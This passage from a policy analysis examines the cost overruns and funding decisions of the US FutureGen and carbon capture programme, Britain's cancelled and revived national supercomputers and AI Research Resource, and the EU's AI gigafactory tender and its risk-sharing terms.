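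In December 2007 the alliance chose a site at Mattoon, Illinois, although DOE had asked it to wait for the environmental decision. That month Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman told the president's advisers that the estimated cost had nearly doubled, from $950 million to $1.8 billion. DOE withdrew in January 2008.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the first estimate was in constant 2004 dollars, while the second included inflation up to 2017.

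| Estimate | Without inflation | With inflation to 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| DOE, 2004 | $950 million | about $1.3 billion |
| Alliance, 2007 | about $1.3 billion | $1.8 billion |

The top right figure is DOE's estimate adjusted using the alliance's rate of inflation, and the others come from GAO. Bodman compared the top left figure with the bottom right one. The increase within either column is about 39 per cent. DOE could have avoided the mistake, because the alliance's report also gave its estimate in constant dollars, and DOE had approved that estimate in March 2007.

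DOE still had reason to worry, because a real increase of 39 per cent is large for a project that had not started construction, and cement prices had risen by about 30 per cent in two years. Officials also said they had lost confidence in the alliance's ability to pay its share, which alone might have justified withdrawing. But they had no written analysis to support their belief that costs would keep rising, and they did not wait the six months or so until the first estimate based on the actual site and equipment. DOE's coal office had studied 13 cheaper versions of the project, several of which would have saved $30 million to $55 million each. Those savings would probably have covered only part of the $370 million increase, but the office had not recommended cancelling.

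DOE replaced FutureGen with an offer to share the cost of carbon capture at several commercial plants. Few companies applied, and a year later DOE had not chosen any of them.

The wrong figure also made the cancellation easier to reverse. After GAO published its findings in March 2009, the new energy secretary, Steven Chu, stressed the project's importance, according to Power Magazine. A decision based on the alliance's finances might have been harder to reverse.

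### FutureGen 2.0

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the economic stimulus law of February 2009, provided almost $1 billion for a new FutureGen. The version Chu announced in August 2010 kept little of the original except its name. It would refit an old power station at Meredosia, Illinois, to burn coal in oxygen and pipe the carbon dioxide 30 miles to a storage site. DOE officials later told GAO that Chu had ordered them to choose the project without a competition.

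According to the Congressional Research Service's *The FutureGen Carbon Capture and Sequestration Project*, the estimated cost then rose from $1.3 billion to $1.65 billion. Ameren, which owned the power station, announced in late 2011 that it would close the plant and leave the project, so the alliance took over its part. In December 2012 Illinois regulators voted 3 to 2 to make utilities buy all the plant's electricity for 20 years. Even with this commitment, the project did not secure the private financing it needed.

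FutureGen's stimulus money expired on 30 September 2015. In April 2013 the Congressional Research Service questioned how far the project would get by then, according to the Washington Examiner's *Congressional report raises doubts about FutureGen*. The FutureGen alliance did not expect to finish building until 2017. By October 2013 the project had spent $74 million of the stimulus money, or about $2 million a month. To use the rest in time, it would have had to spend about $48 million a month from March 2014.

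DOE suspended FutureGen's funding early in 2015 because the alliance could not commit the money by July and spend it by September (Bloomberg Law, *DOE Suspends $1 Billion in FutureGen Funds, Killing Carbon Capture Demonstration Project*, 2015). The alliance could not replace the $1 billion, so it shut the project down. Mercer (2015) reported the alliance's reaction in *FutureGen to be shut down after feds withdraw $1B in funding*.

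### Eight coal projects and one plant

GAO's *Carbon Capture and Storage* (2021) reviewed the wider programme that included FutureGen 2.0. From 2009, DOE chose eight coal projects, counting FutureGen's power plant and pipeline separately, and spent $684 million on them.

| Project | Outcome | Planned DOE spending by that stage | Actual DOE spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petra Nova, Texas | Built | – | $195 million |
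| Hydrogen Energy California | Ended before construction | $75 million | $153 million |
| Texas Clean Energy | Ended before construction | $15 million | $118 million |
| FutureGen power plant | Ended before construction | $40 million | $117 million |
| FutureGen pipeline and storage | Ended before construction | $46 million | $84 million |
| American Electric Power, West Virginia | Company withdrew | – | $17 million |
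| Basin Electric, North Dakota | Company withdrew | – | $0 |
| Southern Company, Alabama | Company withdrew | – | $0 |

DOE spent $472 million on the four projects it ended before construction, almost $300 million more than it had planned for the stages before construction. Petra Nova, the only plant to open, started in late 2016 and piped its carbon dioxide to an oil field. It stopped in May 2020 because oil was cheap, and its owner restarted it in 2023.

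GAO attributed the failures mainly to economics. New drilling methods had made natural gas cheap, so fewer investors wanted coal plants. The companies had also expected Congress to put a price on carbon dioxide, but the Senate never voted on the bill the House passed in 2009. None of the five projects with budgets above $500 million opened. Stricter management could have ended these projects sooner, though it could not have made the plants profitable.

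GAO's list leaves out a plant in Kemper County, Mississippi, which DOE had supported since 2006 under an earlier round of the same programme. Southern Company first planned the plant for Florida and moved it in 2008, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Mismanagement of the Kemper County Plant* (2017). In June 2017, after the cost had reached about $7.5 billion, the company gave up on turning coal into gas there and ran the plant on natural gas.

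### How managers got past the gates

DOE divided each project into definition, design, construction and operation phases. It set a spending target for each phase, and a company had to meet agreed milestones and apply for permission before starting the next. But GAO found that when the four projects missed their milestones, senior DOE leaders directed changes that allowed funding to continue.

DOE reduced the companies' contributions. The private share of FutureGen's power plant design fell from 20 to 1 per cent. For parts of the first phase of Texas Clean Energy, it fell from 50 to 40 per cent and then to 20. DOE also moved money from later phases into the current one at least 26 times across the four projects, 12 of them for Texas Clean Energy. These transfers came to about $205 million. A spending limit is ineffective if managers raise it whenever a company reaches it. DOE also let the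 companies use stimulus money faster, before they had paid their full share.

Chu ordered the FutureGen reductions even though DOE's coal office had warned that the schedule was very optimistic and that costs could rise sharply. FutureGen's private partners had refused to contribute more money until the project had secured financing and spent all the stimulus funds.

DOE officials wanted to give the projects the best chance of success and argued that a larger government share early on would reassure lenders. Government money does reduce a lender's risk, but a smaller private share was also a weaker test of the companies' confidence in their projects, as with the supersonic airliner.

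### Texas Clean Energy

The clearest case is Texas Clean Energy, a new coal plant that the developer Summit planned to finance largely with private money. When DOE signed the agreement in January 2010, it capped its spending on the first phase at $15 million and expected Summit to have lenders and investors in place by December. DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Continued Support of the Texas Clean Energy Project* (2016) found the project still in the first phase more than five years later, with $116 million of federal money spent. The estimated cost had doubled to $3.9 billion. Summit had redesigned the plant after a study costing more than $32 million, which was meant to cut the price by up to $1 billion, but the redesign increased the price.

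DOE suspended payments in February 2016 after the inspector general raised these concerns. According to Power Magazine, DOE gave Summit until 13 May to make progress, then extended the deadline by seven weeks, while the Texas delegation in Congress still supported the plant. DOE ended the agreement in August 2016, and Summit filed for bankruptcy in October 2017.

*The Office of Fossil Energy's Oversight of the Texas Clean Energy Project* (2018), a follow-up audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General, found that DOE had approved $38 million of claims without enough paperwork. The inspector general did not challenge that sum, because outside auditors had found no significant problems with Summit's costs, but questioned another $2.5 million, including possible lobbying, a spa service and catering on a private jet. DOE had obtained one protection, a promise from two companies to pay $13.8 million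 if Summit did not complete the first phase. DOE had to sue them for the money in 2021, and full payment would have covered only about 12 per cent of what it had spent.

### What the spending deadline did

Congress wanted the stimulus money spent quickly to create jobs, although the law also called for prudent management. DOE normally takes up to a year to negotiate such agreements, but it allowed less than three months for the coal projects in the Clean Coal Power Initiative, including Texas Clean Energy. It committed to funding them in full before most had done detailed engineering. Officials told GAO that the rush left some terms provisional and hard to enforce. Southern Company withdrew because it did not have time to assess an investment of almost $700 million.

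The deadline also weakened the gates once work had started. An agency that refuses more money to a late project can usually spend it on a better one. But unspent stimulus money would return to the Treasury, and DOE could not use it for other carbon capture research, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GHG Reduction Technologies Monitor Vol. 10 No. 8*. An official who refused a late project another $20 million would therefore save taxpayers that sum but do nothing for DOE's programme, while approving it would preserve some chance of a plant.

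The same thing nearly happened in Texas with a different time limit. A 2005 law barred DOE from extending the construction period by more than four years, which set the deadline at June 2018. By 2016 Summit needed 35 months to build the plant, so it could not finish in time. DOE's lawyers concluded that the law limited only when federal money could be spent on construction. Officials therefore expected to pay DOE's whole share early, as Summit ordered equipment, and let construction continue after the deadline.

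An agency can select projects carefully even with a spending deadline. DOE used stimulus money with the same expiry date for carbon capture at factories and refineries. It first paid 13 projects for further design work, then chose three for full funding, two of which opened. Comparing these with the coal projects somewhat overstates the value of that method, because the industrial projects had average budgets of about $360 million, against more than $1.4 billion for coal, and did not have to compete with cheap gas in the electricity market.

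The deadline also ended FutureGen, which the gates had not stopped, and roughly $800 million of the project's federal money went unspent. Managers could move a milestone or raise a spending target, but only Congress could change the deadline. GAO concluded from DOE's documents that the department might have kept funding some of the coal projects if Congress had extended the deadline.

### Oversight since 2021

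GAO recommended that DOE choose projects in stages, allow enough time for negotiation and hold projects to their agreed scope, schedule and budget. It also suggested that Congress require regular reports, because better rules inside DOE might not restrain the department's leaders. DOE neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but replied that a new Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations would be best placed to consider them.

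The new office opened in December 2021. According to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026), its awards included formal points for deciding whether to continue, and it planned independent reviews before construction for projects receiving more than $100 million. Congress gave DOE about $21.5 billion for demonstrations, and the money had no expiry date. Managers no longer had to rush to spend it, but they also lost the external deadline that had ended FutureGen.

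The office lost 85 per cent of its staff between January and June 2025, including everyone on the independent review team. In May and October DOE announced that it would terminate 35 of the office's roughly 100 projects, worth up to $6.4 billion. In its letters, it cited high costs, unmet requirements and a poor fit with the department's priorities. GAO received no documents or analysis showing how the projects had fallen short, so it could not check the decisions. The 2008 cancellation was also poorly supported, but DOE had at least published a figure that outsiders could correct.

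DOE abolished the office in a November 2025 reorganisation (Groom, 2025, *Trump energy department reorganizes around fossil, nuclear priorities*). The 2021 recommendations were still not fully in place that month. In February 2026 GAO reported that DOE had no plan for overseeing the remaining projects, and DOE agreed to draw one up.

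## Britain's public AI computers

The British government pays for two kinds of large public computer. The national supercomputer is a general machine that scientists use for simulations such as climate models. The AI Research Resource is a group of machines that specialise in training and running AI. In August 2024 a new government cancelled the next national supercomputer and a fund for more AI machines, but within a year it had promised money for both again.

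### The Edinburgh machine

The existing national supercomputer, ARCHER2, opened at the University of Edinburgh in November 2021 as the 22nd fastest computer in the world, running at 19.5 petaflops, or 19.5 quadrillion calculations a second. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that distributes most public research money, already believed that some scientific questions needed an exascale machine, which runs at 1,000 petaflops, about fifty times as fast as ARCHER2. UKRI had commissioned but not approved a business case for one, according to *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament. Official reviews in 2021 and 2023 also made the case for an exascale machine, and the second called for one by 2026.

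In October 2023 Conservative ministers chose Edinburgh as the site for an exascale computer costing about £800 million. Labour won the election the following July, and in August it cancelled the project along with a £500 million fund for AI supercomputers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments". By then the University of Edinburgh had built a £31 million facility for the machine, according to Times Higher Education.

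Ten months later the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer at the same university, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge*.

| | ARCHER2 | Cancelled machine | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About a tenth of the replacement's | About £800 million | Up to £750 million, including five years' running costs |
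| Speed in petaflops | 19.5 | About 1,000 | Below 1,000 except in the best case |
| Start | November 2021 | – | December 2027 |

The £750 million includes running costs and a contingency, and the £800 million may not have covered the same things. The government may therefore have saved more than £50 million, but it is likely to get a slower machine.

Building work began in earnest in 2026, and the steel frame was complete by September, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) by EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre. EPCC expects the machine to be running in early 2028.

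### Did the money exist?

The two main parties disagree about whether the first machine had a budget. In May 2025 Alan Mak, the Conservatives' technology spokesman, said the project was "fully funded" and asked whether the government would reinstate it. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, answered that the "money never existed" and that the Treasury had sent his department no letter committing it. *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer 'never existed', says technology secretary* (Villegas, 2025) reports both statements.

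Kyle's account fits better with how British budgets work. The Treasury sets departments' budgets in spending reviews that cover a few years at a time, and even in early 2026 only two of DSIT's programmes had a budget running beyond the current period. Ministers who announced a computer in 2023 and expected to pay for most of it later were relying on a future review. John Womersley, a former head of a national research council who was advising the university, said people in Edinburgh "knew this wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead. The Conservatives may well have intended to pay without having allocated the money.

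Even if the project had no budget, the government could probably have afforded it. Spread over five years, £800 million is £160 million a year, a little over 1 per cent of the £12.64 billion that DSIT spent on research and development in 2024–25. In November 2024, three months after the cancellation, Kyle told peers that the chancellor had raised the department's research budget by 8.5 per cent in real terms, according to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). Some of that increase may already have been committed to other things. Still, the government was choosing how to spend its money, and calling the supercomputer "unfunded" made that choice sound like an accounting correction.

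### A stop without a review

Stopping the Edinburgh project cost much less than stopping the American ones. Congress ended the Super Collider after about $2 billion of spending, while the known loss at Edinburgh was the university's £31 million.

The reasoning behind the decision was weaker than its timing. DSIT gave only a financial reason, and ministers overruled two official reviews without commissioning a technical one. The serious technical question was how much to spend on a single very fast computer. Womersley pointed out that for every problem that needs an exascale machine, about ten need a tenth of its power and a hundred need a hundredth, so a country should not put too much of its money into one such machine. A technical review might have recommended one or more smaller machines, which would have given the government either a reason to stick to its decision or a plan to use when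 it changed its mind.

The revival also began with a sum of money, the £750 million that Reeves announced before the government had given firm details of the machine's capacity. The Compute Roadmap, the strategy explaining what the machine was for, followed in July. A half-funded nuclear reactor produces no electricity, but a government short of money can buy a smaller supercomputer. The new machine could therefore stay within budget and still fall well short of what researchers asked for, which a cost overrun figure would not show.

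The main harm from the cancellation was delay. In March 2026 the National Audit Office expected ARCHER2 to close that November, 13 months before its replacement starts. If the ten months between cancellation and revival delayed the new machine by ten months, an uninterrupted project would have left a gap of only about three months. But the auditors also blamed DSIT and UKRI for acting too slowly on recommendations that went back to 2020. UKRI plans to limit the damage by funding a few smaller computers and giving priority to researchers who would have used ARCHER2. The technology industry's trade body, techUK (2025), complained of "inconsistent compute policy" and named the Edinburgh machine.

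The gap would be longer if the university had not already paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection. A new connection can now take several years, so a government that cancelled a computing centre elsewhere might not be able to restart it as quickly.

### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office examined all kinds of research facility and found its clearest cases of over-optimism outside computing. One was an upgrade to a research aircraft that first flew in 1981. The 2021 business case called the work "very low risk" before anyone had done detailed feasibility studies. Designing a new fuel system proved much harder than expected, and the project spent £9.5 million on instruments that it no longer planned to install. In February 2026 UKRI decided to retire the aircraft, after spending £46 million of the £49 million budget.

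UKRI was right to ignore the sunk cost and consider the rising cost of keeping the aircraft flying, the risk that it might not fly after 2029, and the cuts to other research that would have been needed to fund it. But most of the upgrade money had been spent by then, and proper feasibility studies might have revealed the difficulties in 2021.

The other case was the John Innes Centre, a plant science institute whose new buildings are the largest project in UKRI's Infrastructure Fund. UKRI raised its contribution by 16 per cent, from £318 million to £368 million, and the centre also cut the scope of the work. As with the supercomputer, the cost figures understate how far the project has fallen short of its original plan.

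UKRI set the maximum budget for both projects in 2020, before their designs were mature. The research councils that propose projects also want them funded, and UKRI at first had no safeguards against their optimism. But 14 of the 24 projects under way in December 2025 were expected to achieve their aims and faced no major threat to doing so, according to the projects' own assessments.

The auditors found no evidence that, before December 2025, UKRI had slowed or stopped any project to make room for a more important one. The Edinburgh cancellation is consistent with this, because ministers made that decision, and they did so to save money. UKRI then dropped four projects that it had approved and publicly announced. It had wanted to spend about £470 million a year in 2024–25 prices on new infrastructure, but its allocation for the next four years averaged £265 million a year. A budget shortage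 forced this decision too, but UKRI compared the four with projects it thought more important. It had also spent relatively little on them, because they were still at a preliminary stage.

Officials had shown they could divide a project into stages. The National Quantum Computing Centre began in 2020 with a definite plan for its first five years and only indicative costs after that. In July 2025 the Treasury approved at least £287 million for the next ten years. The auditors thought this staged approach was a sensible way to fund a technology whose future nobody could predict.

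### A faster start at Bristol and Cambridge

The AI Research Resource began as a £250 million programme to pay for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, and a less powerful one at Cambridge called Dawn. It serves public researchers, academics and smaller companies, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Most of the money went on Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025. In *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, Olson (2026) describes its prefabricated building, which has a machine room about half the size of a tennis court. Prefabrication probably helped the university build quickly.

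Speed matters more for computers than for most infrastructure. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late because its new hardware and software needed more testing than expected. If it had opened on time, it would have ranked 13th in the world instead of 22nd, and by early 2026 it had fallen to 88th. Isambard-AI fell from 11th in November 2025 to 15th a year later. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* now lists Zenith, a newer machine at Cambridge, beside Isambard-AI instead of Dawn.

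The programme's users include dementia researchers, start-ups and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* counts about 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in Isambard-AI's first year.

By June 2025 the government had promised to make the programme at least twenty times larger by 2030. Isambard-AI had not yet fully opened, so the government could not have based this decision on what researchers had achieved with it. The government now plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing by 2030, including the Edinburgh machine, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

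### What the evaluation measured

In February 2025 the government hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate the programme. The £265,224 contract was worth about 0.1 per cent of the programme's cost. According to the contract notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the evaluation would examine whether better access to computing had led to more scientific output, a skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. The contract ended in March 2026, less than nine months after Isambard-AI fully opened.

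Andy Burnham's new administration had disbanded DSIT by the time the results came out that November, and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published the evaluation. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes peers pressing the administration to explain how it would fund AI and science.

London Economics studied how the programme was set up and surveyed its users. It called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the several years that government infrastructure usually takes, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). London Economics counted 414 projects at 43 universities, which were the heaviest users. The vast majority of the users surveyed thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths said access had led to new innovations, products or services.

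The finding about speed is the strongest, because anyone can check the dates and compare them with other projects. The survey is much weaker evidence, since people who receive free computing time have good reason to praise the scheme, particularly if they want more. A survey of users also leaves out unsuccessful applicants and people who never applied.

The two-fifths figure depends on users' guesses about what they would have done without access. Many had alternatives. A separate survey by the consultancy Technopolis, also for the government, found that almost half of computing users got it through local or private clusters, and that companies relied heavily on commercial cloud services. A start-up that built a product on Isambard-AI might otherwise have rented chips and built it a few months later. Without a comparison group of similar researchers who did not get access, nobody can tell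 how many of the innovations the programme caused.

London Economics called its work a baseline evaluation, meaning a starting point for later measurement rather than an approved budget. Such a study can't fairly be expected to prove an effect on science within a year. But the UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises officials to plan a clearly defined baseline early, and a survey of people who already have access cannot replace a record of what they were doing before they got it.

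### Six pounds for every pound

A companion report gave a central estimate of £6 in economic returns for every £1 of public spending on Britain's AI computing investments. The figure covers these investments as a whole, so it is not a measured return on the AI Research Resource.

The return would fall to £1 only if five-sixths of the estimated benefits were not real or would have happened without the spending, but errors that large are possible. Isambard-AI had been fully open for only 16 months when the report appeared, so most of its benefits must still be forecasts. The owners of the Great Plains coal plant went from forecasting a large profit to forecasting a larger loss in little more than three years.

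A return of more than £1 also does not show that a project is the best use of the money. To judge that, officials would need comparable estimates for other kinds of research spending. The National Audit Office found that UKRI's decision-makers rely mainly on scientific merit instead of such ratios, because the benefits of a single research facility are hard to predict. The £6 figure is therefore more useful for defending the programme than for deciding how large it should be.

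### How much computing Britain needs

London Economics found that the programme had enough capacity to meet demand in the period it studied, though it saw signs of a shortage as the government's venture fund, Sovereign AI, began giving start-ups computing time. The University of Bristol says every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Later growth in demand explains only part of the difference, because Bristol's claim also covers the early calls. Both statements could be true if many applicants asked for more time than they needed, which is likely when the time is free, or if successful applicants did not use all the time they were given.

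Technopolis's forecast is larger and harder to believe. Salmon reports that, according to Technopolis, British users need 33 billion to 40 billion GPU hours a year, measured in Nvidia H100 chips, and will need 1.1 trillion by 2031. Current demand equals about four million H100s running all year. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw nearly 3 gigawatts, while Britain had less than 2 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres in mid-2025. Much of the work could run abroad, but Technopolis also estimated that national facilities meet about 15 per cent of the demand. That would take more than half a million H100s, and Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips. Either one of the figures is badly wrong or the 15 per cent does not refer to GPU hours.

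The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry into the UK's AI computing capacity on 23 November 2026 and will accept written evidence until 15 January 2027. According to Business Quarter's *Lords examine UK's AI computing capacity* (2026), the committee will ask whether Britain lacks computers or whether people cannot get access to the ones it has. It will also examine what "sovereign" AI capability means and how far the government can rely on private promises to build data centres. The roadmap aims for at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity by 2030, more than three times the 2025 level, and private investors are to pay for much of it.

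The committee can ask for better data, starting with how many GPU hours applicants requested, received and used, but it cannot fund or cancel a computer. The data would matter soon, because the Bristol team already wants money for a bigger machine in the field opposite Isambard-AI.

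## Europe's AI gigafactories

Britain paid for its AI supercomputers directly. The European Union (EU) wants companies to build much larger ones, which it calls AI gigafactories, in data centres big enough to train and run very large AI models. It plans to help by promising to buy some of the computing time.

On 30 July 2026 the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. The European Commission is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes investors will add €20 billion, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

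News reports at the launch gave every gigafactory at least 100,000 advanced chips. In EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), that minimum applies only to three large sites, while four medium sites need 75,000. Both kinds can open with far fewer:

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips at full size | 75,000 | 100,000 |
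| EU money committed, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money envisaged later, per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Most the EU and member states together can spend, per site | €1 billion | €2 billion |

EuroHPC measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100 equivalents, so a site with newer, faster chips needs fewer of them. JUPITER, a German supercomputer that EuroHPC uses as its benchmark, equals about 24,000 H100s. A medium gigafactory could therefore open with about as much computing capacity as a machine Europe already has.

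### Bids so far

Bidding was due to close on 12 November. EuroHPC extended the deadline to 3 December, and on 5 November it gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027. Some member states needed more time to finish their budgets and commit their share, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC also told everyone who had already bid to resubmit, for technical reasons.

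Bidding for the large sites has closed, but EuroHPC had not announced the bidders by 5 December. A few companies have declared their plans. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton formed a group in November to bid for a gigafactory spread across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). At least one of its sites would need 75,000 chips, because bidders cannot reach that minimum by combining smaller sites. The German cloud company Polarise (2026) said in August that it intended to join a consortium.

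EuroHPC expected to sign contracts about two months after bidding closed. On that timetable, it would sign contracts for the medium sites around April 2027, and those sites could open as late as October 2028.

### Paying for a working machine

The law behind the scheme, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), gives the EU two ways to support a gigafactory. The EU can pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing infrastructure and own that share for at least five years, or it can promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. Either way, one or more participating countries must at least match the EU's contribution. EuroHPC chose the second option.

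A winning consortium will sign a framework contract, which sets the general terms, and a first purchase contract. It then has up to 18 months to get the site running with the first chips. Once the site passes a technical audit, the public buyers pay for five years. The payments are quarterly, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), a June briefing that EuroHPC marked as preliminary. The consortium pays for the building, the running costs and, because the public contribution is capped, any overrun.

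Half of the public buyers' first purchase from a medium site, and 40 per cent from a large one, will be ready-made services such as access to hosted AI models, which suit public offices and small companies without AI staff. The rest will mainly be chip time with software for training and adapting models.

The 17 per cent cap makes the headline figures doubtful. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure to receive the full €1 billion from the EU, but EuroHPC estimates the whole investment in a gigafactory at €4 billion to €5 billion or more. Across all seven sites, the EU would pay its full €5 billion only if the consortia spent about €29 billion on computing infrastructure, not counting buildings. Either the total will be well above €30 billion or the public contribution will be less than €10 billion.

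Although €10 billion of the money is public and €20 billion is private, the consortia must raise all the construction funding, because public payments start only when a site opens.

### One billion euros committed

The EU has committed €1 billion of its planned €5 billion, from the budget that ends in 2027. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which the EU has not yet adopted. If member states match the €1 billion, committed public money would total €2 billion, or about 7 per cent of the advertised €30 billion.

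Eighteen member states have joined the purchase, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call*, but the delay for the medium sites suggests that part of their share was still uncertain in November. EuroHPC accepts bids only for countries whose governments have sent a formal letter committing money, a safeguard that the Super Collider lacked.

### Who loses if something goes wrong

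The regulation's two forms of support divide the risks differently:

| What goes wrong | EU buys computing time | EU pays for part of the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Chips arrive late | Pays nothing until the site is ready | May have paid for equipment it cannot use |
| Market prices fall | Keeps paying the agreed price | Owns equipment that is worth less |
| Public users do not come | Probably still pays, but can resell the time | Has idle equipment |
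| The consortium fails | Stops paying and loses the computing time | Still has a claim to its share of the equipment |

If chips arrive late, the consortium pays interest on its loans while earning nothing, and researchers wait. Delays are a real risk because the most advanced chips are American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia get them, according to CDE Almería. The tender's timetable sets no penalty for taking longer than 18 months, so any penalty would have to be in the contract. EuroHPC also said in the June briefing that purchase contracts can run for up to two years after the framework contract expires, which could make it easier to excuse a late site.

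A fall in market prices would hurt both the public buyers and the consortium. The buyers pay a fixed price for each type of chip, so they carry the same risk as under the price guarantees for synthetic fuel. If market prices halved two years into the five-year, €400 million purchase from a large site, the buyers would overpay by €120 million. The consortium would probably lose more, because it has to sell the rest of its capacity at the market price. EuroHPC has better protection in the second phase, when the price for a given amount of computing cannot exceed the starting price and will reflect improvements in chips.

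It is unclear whether public buyers must pay for computing time that researchers do not use. Under the tender, they pay for services that are "procured and available", which suggests that they pay regardless of use, but in the briefing EuroHPC described payment for services "delivered". Public buyers can resell unused time, but if researchers do not want it because it has become cheap elsewhere, the buyers will resell it at a loss.

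The consortium may fail if it attracts too few private customers. The public buyers would lose little on their purchases, since they pay after each quarter. But EuroHPC expects some bidders to draw on national development banks and the European Investment Bank, which the member states own. Those lenders could lose money, as the US government did when the owners of the Great Plains coal plant defaulted. Governments would also be under pressure to rescue a half-empty site with valuable equipment.

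If everything goes well, buying computing time costs more than paying up front. Suppose the public buyers promise €400 million in equal quarterly payments over five years, starting when the site opens 18 months after signing. If investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, that promise is worth about €270 million to them at signing. It costs governments that can borrow at 3 per cent about €350 million. Governments pay the difference, roughly €80 million, to leave the construction risk with the investors.

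That price looks reasonable compared with the American carbon capture programme, which spent $472 million on four coal projects that it ended before construction. Under EuroHPC's terms, those projects would have received nothing. EuroHPC's terms also fix the public contribution, whereas Clinch River's fixed the private one.

### Is the second phase a real gate?

The gigafactories reach full size only in a second phase, which needs the €4 billion. Before EuroHPC can release the money, the EU must adopt its next budget, set up a successor to EuroHPC and approve the spending. The consortium must also have met objectives in its contract. It then has up to 12 months to install the remaining chips, and EuroHPC audits the result.

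The main decision is therefore about the EU's budget as a whole, which the governments and the European Parliament will negotiate without judging individual sites. They will also have little evidence, because the new budget starts in January 2028 and the target for opening the sites is mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). EuroHPC plans to sign the second contracts as soon as money is available, so it could commit most of the €4 billion before any site has been open for a year.

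The contractual objectives could still stop a badly run site, depending on what they are. The tender's rules for the second phase set no minimum level of use and no review date. The audit after expansion is technical and takes place once the chips are installed. Missed construction targets might therefore block the money, but poor use would block it only if the contract makes use a condition.

The bidding rules also make it harder to refuse second-phase funding. EuroHPC tells bidders to assume in their financial projections that they will receive all the second-phase money, and it awards points for the size of the expansion they promise. It will not hold a new competition for the second phase. If the money did not come, a medium consortium could have only a third of its planned chips and a business plan that assumed all of them. It would then have a strong case for government help.

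The gate limits what the EU can lose, because the framework contract does not oblige it to pay the €4 billion. Congress had a similar gate in the synthetic fuels programme, but oil prices had fallen before it had to decide. The EU may have to decide before it knows whether researchers and companies want the computing time.

### Foreign cloud companies as anchor customers

The public buyers will take only part of each gigafactory's capacity, so the consortium needs other large customers. EuroHPC allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to be among them, and most hyperscalers are American. A hyperscaler can run its own services on the chips it rents, and EuroHPC exempts those services from the general sovereignty conditions, which are meant to keep data and control within the EU.

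Open Future, a European think tank, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the companies with enough demand to make gigafactories profitable are likely to be the ones whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It cites the Commission's own finding that European data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner. Open Future also questions whether European companies and researchers will need computing on this scale. It argues that by building ahead of demand, the EU is steering European AI towards very large models.

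EuroHPC requires an entity controlled from within the EU to lead each consortium. Operators must screen users throughout the site, including a hyperscaler's customers, and a public governance body must approve access agreements with foreign companies that might threaten EU interests. Bidders must also show how they will widen their customer base over time. None of these rules limits the share of the chips that one foreign company can rent. Before the tender opened, the European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 European AI companies, had called for robust safeguards.

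The sites could never have been fully independent. EuroHPC wants them to be immune from foreign laws that reach into Europe, but in the June briefing it also told consortia using American chips to comply with American restrictions on those chips.

The Commission argues that private investors will keep the scheme realistic. EuroHPC calls the model "predominantly industrial, market-driven" and wants sites that can eventually survive without operating subsidies. Independent financial experts will assess each business plan, and financial feasibility counts for 40 per cent of the quality score. The earlier projects support part of this argument. American aircraft makers refused to pay a quarter of the cost of a supersonic airliner, and the private owners of Great Plains built it on time and within budget.

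But investors only push a project towards what makes money. A consortium that rented most of its chips to Microsoft could repay its lenders and still do little for European start-ups or researchers. Requiring more European customers would serve the EU's aim better but make the site harder to finance. EuroHPC has largely left this trade-off to the bidders, although it could have capped the share of capacity that any one customer can rent.

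### Exit, audit and safety

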